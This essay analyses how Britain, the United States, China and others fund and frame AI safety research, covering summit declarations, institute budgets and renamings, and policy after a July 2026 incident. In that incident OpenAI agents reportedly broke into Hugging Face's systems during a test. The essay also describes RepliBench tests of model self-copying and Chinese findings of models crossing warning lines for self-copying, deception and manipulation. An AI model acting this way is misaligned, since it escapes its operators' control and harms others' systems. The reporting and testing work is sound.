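At the Paris summit, the emphasis moved further from safety. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) put access, jobs and the environment alongside safety. The summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The statement had sixty-one signatories, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, but Britain and the United States did not sign it.

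The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A spokesperson denied that Britain was following the United States and, according to BusinessCloud, said the decision was "about our own national interest". Governments are unlikely to state strategic interest much more directly than this. The renaming of UK AISI three days later suggests that ministers did want more emphasis on security. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what the government disagreed with in the declaration.

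The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the government reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. DW reports that he also warned countries against depending on technology from authoritarian states. He spoke about both wealth and security but used neither to argue for safety research.

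Governments reached agreement again in New Delhi in February 2026, at a summit that Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes as the first of the series in the Global South. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted eighty-six countries and two international organisations among the first signatories, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of ninety-one. The full text, which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The signatories called for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and supported voluntary measures led by industry.

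Britain's objections to the Paris statement apply at least as well to the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security and offers only voluntary, non-binding initiatives on governance. Yet Britain signed it. At all four summits, Britain made the same decision as the United States on whether to sign, which makes it harder to accept Britain's denial that it was following the United States in Paris. But four cases are very few, and Britain had other reasons to sign in 2026, including good relations with India, with which it had recently concluded a trade agreement.

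The American change of position is easier to understand. Although the declaration contains much language about shared benefits and wider access, similar to what American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris, it also emphasises national sovereignty and makes its initiatives voluntary. The United States gave up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is poor evidence that it had come to share the declaration's ethical aims.

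Eight months after signing a declaration without the word "safety", the British government announced more money for UK AISI. In Britain's case, the change in vocabulary from Bletchley to New Delhi was therefore not a sign that the government would spend less on safety research.

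## Public budgets for AI safety research

Britain plans to spend more on its AI safety institute than any other government with a figure in the table below, and about eight times as much as the United States. Wealth and a stake in the industry don't explain the gap, since the American economy is far larger and American companies build most frontier models. The table covers funding for AI safety research and model testing, but not general AI research.

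| Country | Programme | Host | Amount and period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Science ministry | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year to 2029/30 | Understand what advanced AI can do and test ways to reduce its risks |
| Britain | Safeguarded AI | ARIA, a research agency | £59m over several years | Mathematical guarantees of safety |
| Britain and partners | The Alignment Project | UK AISI | £27m by February 2026, partly private | Make AI systems act as people intend |
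| United States | CAISI | Commerce Department | Up to $10m in the 2026 financial year | AI research, standards and testing |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Safe development and use of AI |
| European Union | Technical work for the AI Office | European Commission | About €9m, offered in 2025 | Assess severe risks from general-purpose models |
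| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Agency of the industry ministry | No separate public figure | Methods and standards for safety testing |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Research institute under the science ministry | No separate public figure | Evaluate AI risks |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | University, with state funding | S$50m from 2022, not only for AI | Research on trustworthy technology |
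| India | Safe and Trusted AI | Electronics and IT ministry | 204.6m rupees over five years from 2024 | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Industry department | A$29.9m, committed in 2025 | Test advanced AI and advise on its risks |
| China | State laboratories, universities and grants | Several bodies | No public total | Varies by body |

These amounts can't be added up because they cover different periods, and some of the Alignment Project's money may come out of UK AISI's own budget. Singapore's centre began with a broader interest in privacy and trust, and became the country's AI safety institute only in 2024. The European figure covers outside contractors but not the AI Office's own staff. Governments with no figure listed may still be spending a good deal, because the Japanese and South Korean institutes belong to larger public bodies and Chinese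 safety research is spread across many public bodies.

### Britain's three programmes

The figures for UK AISI come from a research plan that the British science ministry published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The institute's predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million. Under the plan, UK AISI's budget would fall from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and stay there for four years, so inflation would reduce its real value further. DSIT wrote in a footnote that the money was "to maintain current operations". ARIA's budget would rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same years.

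Ministers had changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" eight months earlier. The planned cut suggests that security language does not reliably bring in money, though it may have prevented a larger cut. Ministers promised the institute more money in the October 2026 Budget, so it will probably receive more than the planned £240 million over the four years. DSIT warned that its figures were only a guide and that it would move money away from disappointing programmes.

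Britain's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. The government may well care about people outside Britain, since it pays foreign researchers for results anyone can use. But a purely self-interested government would also have to fund foreigners, because few people specialise in alignment and many of them work abroad.

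ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds ambitious research with a high chance of failure. Its Safeguarded AI programme would require an AI system to prove that its plans are safe. For an AI that helps balance an electricity grid, researchers would build a mathematical model of the grid and define what must not happen, such as a blackout at a hospital. The AI would have to supply a proof for each plan that the chance of a blackout stays below a set limit. A separate program, simple enough for people to trust, would check the proof before the plan took effect. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model, and people's responses to an AI's advice are much harder to model than the flow of current through a cable.

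ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is weak evidence about ministers' motives, even though the state pays for it. Parliament gave ARIA unusual independence, and its programme directors decide what to fund. The spending mostly reflects the judgement of David Dalrymple, who designed the programme.

### Ten million dollars or fifty-five

CAISI received at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year, which ended in September, though some reports give the figure as $55 million. The spending act, in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), provides $1.249 billion for the main research account of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains CAISI, but that passage doesn't mention CAISI. Congress put the details in a separate explanatory statement. Section 4 of the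 act gives this statement the same effect on how agencies allocate money as the usual joint statement by House and Senate negotiators.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes language requiring NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and providing "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years.

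Some of the confusion comes from describing the whole $55 million as safety money. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) lists $10 million for CAISI and assigns part of the remaining $45 million to the AI Safety Institute, which is CAISI's former name. ARI, an American advocacy group, wrote that NIST would get "up to" $55 million for AI, although that figure was the minimum. Some of the other $45 million probably supports safety, because NIST also studies how to measure whether AI systems are reliable. But counting all $55 million as money for testing frontier models would overstate American spending on that testing more than fivefold.

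NIST's total budget rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, but funding for its laboratories fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million (NIST, 2026). Nearly all of the increase, $663 million, went to projects that members of Congress had chosen for particular places and institutions.

People who lobby for NIST's AI budget often use strategic arguments. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for money for AI testing, security and interpretability (research on how models work internally) to help maintain "the United States' edge". ARI similarly praised the 2026 budget for keeping the country at the "global forefront" of AI. People who mainly care about safety might also use such arguments to persuade a Congress worried about China.

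Supporters in both parties want CAISI to have more money. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill that would give it a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing in July that it really needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported.

Obernolte had proposed that sum during the June debate, but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet tell how much CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money, since the experts it wants to hire can earn far more at private companies. Obernolte also cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

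Authorised money becomes available only through spending bills, however, and the committees that write them had other priorities. The House bill for 2027 would cut NIST's research by $119 million, to $725 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, to protect technology from "foreign adversaries". The bureau had $235 million in 2026, so the increase alone is about eighteen times CAISI's budget. Export controls cover much more than AI, but senators evidently found it easy to justify a large increase by citing a foreign threat.

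None of this was law when the Senate committee released its bills in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that the US government was running on stopgap funding until 11 December. Stopgap laws usually keep agency funding near the previous year's level. Britain promised new public money for AI safety that autumn, while CAISI had not yet received an increase.

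Other American agencies fund some safety research. In 2023 the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe machine learning, with help from the charity Open Philanthropy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pays teams to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses. Finding these weaknesses could stop a weapon from mistaking a bus for a tank, but it could also bring the weapon into use sooner, so not all of the money counts as safety spending.

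### Spending on capability, adoption and defence

Britain gives safety an unusually large share of its AI budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, including £240 million (12%) for UK AISI. Up to £500 million is for a Sovereign AI Unit to help create "national AI champions", and the plan also funds a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research. The government announced a separate £1.2 billion for digital services, including AI tools for the civil service. Adding all of that to the £2 billion would reduce UK AISI's share to 7.5%.

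Safety gets a much smaller share elsewhere. Canada's C$2.4 billion AI package in 2024 included C$50 million, about 2%, for its safety institute. India assigned 0.2% of its national AI mission's budget to Safe and Trusted AI and 44% to computing. In 2025, the European Commission announced plans for a €20 billion fund to build very large AI computing centres. The fund would be more than two thousand times the value of the Commission's safety contracts.

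These shares make governments seem to value safety less than they do, because computing centres are expensive, while a testing institute mainly needs skilled staff. A government that valued safety and capability equally would still spend much more on capability. A more useful question is whether safety researchers could do valuable work with more money. In CAISI's case, both its sponsor in Congress and the president's science adviser think they could.

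Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 US federal contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026 that mentioned AI in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts, which could eventually be worth $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value, and the Department of Health and Human Services came second, at $138 million.

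The $91.8 billion is a ceiling that the government may never reach, so the $7.2 billion is the better figure to compare with CAISI's budget. Spread over the period, it is about $2.8 billion a year, or 280 times CAISI's budget. This comparison is rough because the search missed AI contracts whose descriptions didn't use the term, and some of the contracts it found may include safety testing. Denford and colleagues also count 489 contracts in their 2024 data but attribute 657 to the Defense Department alone, which makes their growth rates hard to trust. But no plausible correction would bring safety spending close to military AI spending.

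The administration wants to widen the gap. Its 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion for drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports a $5 billion commitment to AI in science, made while overall federal research funding was due to fall. The government is evidently willing to fund AI when it expects the technology to bring power or discoveries, even while cutting science.

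### Children and mental health

American families have already sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. If concern for health decided budgets, we might expect governments to fund research on how often chatbots cause such harm, which children are most at risk and what would protect them.

Governments have mostly responded with rules. A 2025 California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy on their own. Australia's online safety regulator adopted codes to keep chatbots from giving children sexual material or encouraging self-harm. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children, which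 may produce useful evidence but isn't a research programme.

Congress has also responded to other everyday harms without budgeting for research. According to Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* (2026), Congress praised a ban on robocalls that use AI-generated voices, worried that such calls were becoming harder to detect, and asked for a briefing within 60 days.

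In 2022 Congress authorised the National Institutes of Health to spend up to $25 million a year on research into how technology and media, including AI, affect children's development. That is more than twice CAISI's budget, but it also has to cover television, social media and video games, and Congress still had to provide the money separately. In 2024 UK AISI announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI, including its effects on services such as health care. The institute also studies whether people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, but its published budget doesn't list this work separately.

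The £100 million for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is much larger than any of these sums. A laboratory costs more to run than a survey of teenagers, so the amounts don't directly measure concern. Still, the pattern resembles American spending after the anthrax letters, when health funding grew fastest for threats that could also come from an attack.

The small research budgets do not mean that governments care little about children's health. Rules cost the treasury almost nothing, but legislators have to overcome opposition from companies that can lose customers. Busby's account of moral campaigns implies that grants should be easier to win than limits on a profitable industry, but with chatbots and children, campaigners seem to have won the limits first. This may be partly because many of the American rules came from states, which can regulate products but leave most health research to the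 federal government. Parents may also see no need to wait years for a study before a company stops its chatbot from discussing methods of suicide with a child.

### What a small budget can mean

Britain spends far more on AI safety research than the United States, although public goods theory suggests that the United States, with its large population and most of the industry, should have more reason to pay for it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë*, relaying the Associated Press, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The second estimate seems closer, since the British institute's £60 million is worth roughly $80 million. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends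 about sixty times as much as the United States.

One explanation is that Britain gets more national benefit from its institute than the United States does from its own. Britain has few frontier developers, so testing American models gives it early knowledge of them and some influence over the companies that make them. Strict testing also has fewer drawbacks for Britain than for the United States. These strategic reasons could explain the gap even if ministers in both countries cared equally about humanity.

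American spending may also be larger than it looks. ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* reports $78.1 billion for the national intelligence programme and a separate $31 billion for military intelligence, but the government keeps the details secret. If intelligence agencies spent 0.1% of the $78.1 billion on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, that would be $78 million, about as much as UK AISI's whole budget. There is no public evidence of whether they spend this much.

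The work a budget pays for can also change without the budget showing it. CAISI received $10 million a year in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. By November 2026 it had changed its name a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Secret tests may still protect Americans, but they do much less for people in other countries than published ones, so the same $10 million bought less of a global public good.

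The American government may also spend little because it expects companies to pay. Under an agreement with President Trump in September 2026, leading AI companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and work with outside auditors. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in December that they had promised to set up internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether they have complied. Officials could reasonably think that companies know their own models best and should pay to make them safe. Officials who cared little about safety would also find the arrangement convenient, because it costs little and doesn't delay anyone.

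These two kinds of official should differ on whether to check the companies' work. A company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, so a government serious about relying on companies would want its own inspectors, and would have to pay them or make the companies pay. In American drug regulation, manufacturers pay for their own clinical trials, and their fees cover almost half the budget of the Food and Drug Administration, whose staff decide whether a drug may go on sale. CAISI receives no such fees and has no power to decide whether a product may be released. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more money and support, so industry-wide opposition can't explain why CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million.

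## How the British, American and Chinese programmes changed

CAISI's budget stayed level, but a programme can change a good deal even when its funding doesn't. Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, within four months of each other. Some critics thought the governments were abandoning work they no longer valued. Others thought the same work was continuing under a name that politicians would find easier to defend. If the new names were only meant to protect the work, the institutes should have kept studying roughly the same subjects, whereas if the governments were narrowing it, subjects with no obvious security use should have disappeared.

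### Britain: from taskforce to Security Institute

The British programme began largely as industrial policy. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Ministers wanted "sovereign capabilities" for Britain and cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple productivity growth. In June they chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". By September the group called itself the Frontier AI Taskforce and was using money announced mainly for competitiveness to recruit researchers who would test models for dangerous abilities.

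Sunak gave different reasons in a speech that October. He warned that terrorists might use AI to build weapons and that, in the most unlikely and extreme case, humanity could lose control of it completely. He argued that companies should not judge the safety of their own systems, and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He also wanted Britain to lead the world in the field, and promised not to rush into regulation. A week later the government turned the taskforce into UK AISI, whose mission was to minimise surprise "to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

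Security officials were involved from the start. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, as well as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a senior doctor.

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. Within weeks the new government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying nobody had budgeted for them. It kept UK AISI, which still had "safety" in its name. The institute's survival through a change of party and a search for savings makes it harder to argue that only a new name could have saved it.

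Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's government partners. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, which oversees policing. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

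Ministers gave growth as a reason too. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle described the government's plan to make the country richer through AI and argued that none of it was possible without mitigating the risks. On the day of the renaming, he announced a partnership with Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that the partners would explore how AI could improve public services, and that ministers wanted similar agreements with other leading companies to raise productivity. The government was therefore seeking deals with firms whose models its institute tested. This gave ministers a reason to avoid disputes with those firms, though it need not have weakened the tests.

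Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Readers can check this claim by comparing the launch plan of November 2023 with the research agenda of May 2025.

| Subject | Launch plan, 2023 | Research agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chemical, biological and cyber abilities | The same, with crimes such as fraud added |
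| Loss of control | Tests for deceiving operators, self-copying and resisting intervention | Tests of autonomous systems, with research on control and alignment added |
| Effects on society | Bias, discrimination, manipulation, wellbeing and trust in democracy | Manipulation, emotional reliance on AI and society's resilience |
| Safeguards | How well developers' protections work | The same, with research on better ones |

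Work on loss of control continued and expanded. In his statement (also reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. To do so, a model would have to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keep the copy running. The researchers divided this process into 20 families of tasks. In 15 of them, the best model they tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. They judged that no model could yet carry out the whole process. Three months later the institute launched the Alignment Project.

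Kyle was right about most of the institute's work but not about its research on bias, which the 2025 agenda leaves out. At the launch in 2023, ministers had said the institute would examine every kind of risk, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. It did a little work on bias, and in early 2024 it drew attention to image generators that produced mostly non-white faces when asked for a poor white person.

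Ministers also changed whom they said they were protecting. In 2023 they named humanity. In 2025 Kyle spoke of British citizens "and those of our allies", and his statement to Parliament promised to share research with allies. But the institute still published RepliBench for anyone to read, so the benefits weren't yet limited to Britain and its allies.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence laboratory. It thought the government was turning its attention to military uses of frontier AI, and that frontier models were themselves a danger to national security because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. The AI Security Institute could help by finding those vulnerabilities. It is less clear whether it would then advise against using the models, since its published agenda covers measuring and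 reducing risk but not when the armed forces should do without them.

### The United States: from safety to standards to "Super Intelligence"

President Biden's administration announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after his executive order on AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST's notice inviting organisations to join a supporting consortium, gave the purpose as "safe and trustworthy AI", particularly for the most advanced systems. The institute's strategy of May 2024 rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo argued that safety helps innovation. According to the US Department of Commerce, she also wanted societies that uphold human rights to write the rules for AI, so even the early case for the institute combined ethics with American influence.

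The early work already had a strong security element. In November 2024 the American institute and UK AISI published joint tests of an Anthropic model, covering biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. The same month, the American institute formed a taskforce on national security risks with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

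Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement, which dropped mentions of AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness and added a request to work on reducing "ideological bias". The institute changed its name about three months later.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. He justified the change in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* by saying that governments had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But he kept national security as the new centre's main purpose. CAISI would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look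 for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It would also resist foreign regulation of American technology and help secure American "dominance" of international standards.

Much depends on the word "demonstrable". A model that helps a novice write malicious software poses a risk that testers can demonstrate in an afternoon. In 2025 nobody could demonstrate that a model would escape its developers and do serious damage. The mission didn't forbid research on loss of control, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on controlling and interpreting AI systems. But the mission put the subject outside the centre's stated focus. The health institutes also disappeared from the named partners, while the intelligence agencies joined them. (The list was only of examples, so the health institutes may still have taken part.)

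By March 2026, promoting the American AI industry had become a prominent aim of CAISI. NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two resemble the work of a safety institute. Yet the centre gained access to more models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test models before and after release. In 2024 it had such agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic.

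On 29 May 2026 NIST also renamed the consortium, saying it would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American technology. In its 2023 official notice, NIST sought measurements that would promote "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". NIST (2026) repeated most of that sentence but shortened the aim to "the development and use of AI".

The consortium's work changed less than that sentence did. Of its six new task groups, one would continue earlier research on chemical and biological security. Others would develop ways to assess risks, document models and check whether a system meets its design requirements. The sixth, run with an intelligence research agency, would look for ways to stop language models from leaking secrets or reasoning badly when analysts use them. NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the previous work would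 continue and that activity would resume "in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening. Outsiders may find it hard to learn more, because members can describe the consortium in public only in words that NIST has supplied and must send NIST any opinion article for clearance before publication.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn but kept nearly the same mission. The change came after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defined the new term as the same technologies as the old one. The mission in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

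The order to stop publishing assessments mattered more. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the order on 10 June, but NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released six days later. If the order covered only American models, the government was hiding its own companies' weaknesses while publicising a rival's. A more innocent explanation is that anyone could already test GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had released its weights, whereas a report on an American company's unreleased model might help attackers before the company had fixed anything.

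### Narrowing or protective relabelling?

Observers disagreed about the American renaming from the start. Carvao (2025), writing a month afterwards, said it marked a "deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". MacKenzie works for ARI, which lobbies for the centre's funding and so had good reason to flatter the administration that controlled it.

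Both were partly right, because the renamings affected subjects differently. Fairness lost its place in both countries, while research on biological and cyber misuse continued. Britain expanded its work on loss of control, while the United States left it out of its institute's stated focus. The British renaming therefore looks like protective relabelling for alignment researchers but a real narrowing for bias researchers. The American changes look more like narrowing, especially after the centre began promoting the adoption of American products.

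The best evidence that renaming protected the American institute, now called CAISI, is that it still exists. It owed its position to an order that Trump revoked, it had no permanent basis in law, and its original name contained the word "safety", which his officials disliked. Renaming it let Lutnick keep the testers while claiming a break with Biden. But CAISI might have survived under its old name, because AI companies wanted a single point of contact in government and officials wanted someone who could examine Chinese models. Neither the British nor the American renaming brought more money at the time.

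Security language may have done more to keep the centre open than to keep it independent. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying The Information, reported the administration's explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the president's staff make decisions. Some people the Associated Press interviewed feared that politicians would alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring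 it more money.

### China: safety, stability and development

Chinese has one ordinary word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so Chinese officials could not have replaced one with the other as Kyle did. They have usually paired *anquan* with development. In its 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, described AI as a focus of international competition and a new engine of growth. It expected AI to help the state predict social problems and called AI's role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. It also told officials to take AI's risks seriously and keep its development "safe, reliable and controllable".

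Concern for social stability shaped China's first binding rules on chatbots and similar systems. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public is exempt, however capable the model is. This exemption suggests that regulators were worried mainly about what the public would read rather than about loss of control, since a model could escape from a laboratory before any customer used it.

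China's official case for AI safety widened in 2024. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a part of its reform programme that also covered workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biological hazards. This placed AI among everyday matters of public safety rather than presenting it as a foreign enemy's weapon. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), took this as a sign that concerns long held by some Chinese scientists had reached the leadership. In September a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the possibility of future systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and competing with humans for control.

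State-backed laboratories have since studied these dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that society should not accept. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models had crossed those for self-copying or deception. The laboratory published these results, which address much the same questions that UK AISI studies.

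International standing was also a motive. At the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing universities and research bodies whose main function was to represent China abroad, not to test models. Some of its members do serious safety research, so the association wasn't simply a front, but it also meant the government gained representation among the institutes without building a new one.

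*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Chinese officials tightened control over technology companies when the economy and the industry looked strong, and relaxed it when China seemed to be falling behind, as it did after the release of ChatGPT. Xi Jinping addressed both development and control in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He called for self-reliance in the technology and for systems for early warning and emergency response.

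If Singer and Sheehan are right, safety in China competes with growth more than with concern for foreigners. This is hard to confirm because there is no public total for research funding, and because Chinese researchers are less free than Western ones to contradict the official reasons.

### What governments did after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Governments could no longer dismiss the danger of AI systems acting outside their operators' control as purely theoretical. If states fund research in response to evidence of danger, funding should have risen in the following months, particularly in the United States, where both companies were based.

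The American government had begun to act before the Hugging Face attack. On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. He asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order ruled out any compulsory licence. The House Science Committee's bill to write CAISI into law dates from late June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so it can't have been a response to the attack either.

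The White House then sought voluntary promises from companies and ordered a review. Six companies signed its accord in September. The Associated Press links Trump's appeal for "tremendous self-policing" to alarming reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until early 2027, to recommend a federal response. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. By November the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

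Congress produced proposals but no law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone a recess until members had passed safeguards. A bill that Jay Obernolte co-wrote in the summer would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that Republicans still hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress met in January, and described it as an attempt to make weak regulation permanent. If that description is right, a legislator who wanted more safety research might reasonably vote against the bill.

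The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Testing a model's hacking ability does not show whether it would hack without being told to, as the agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Lori Trahan's revision of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, addresses this problem more directly. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

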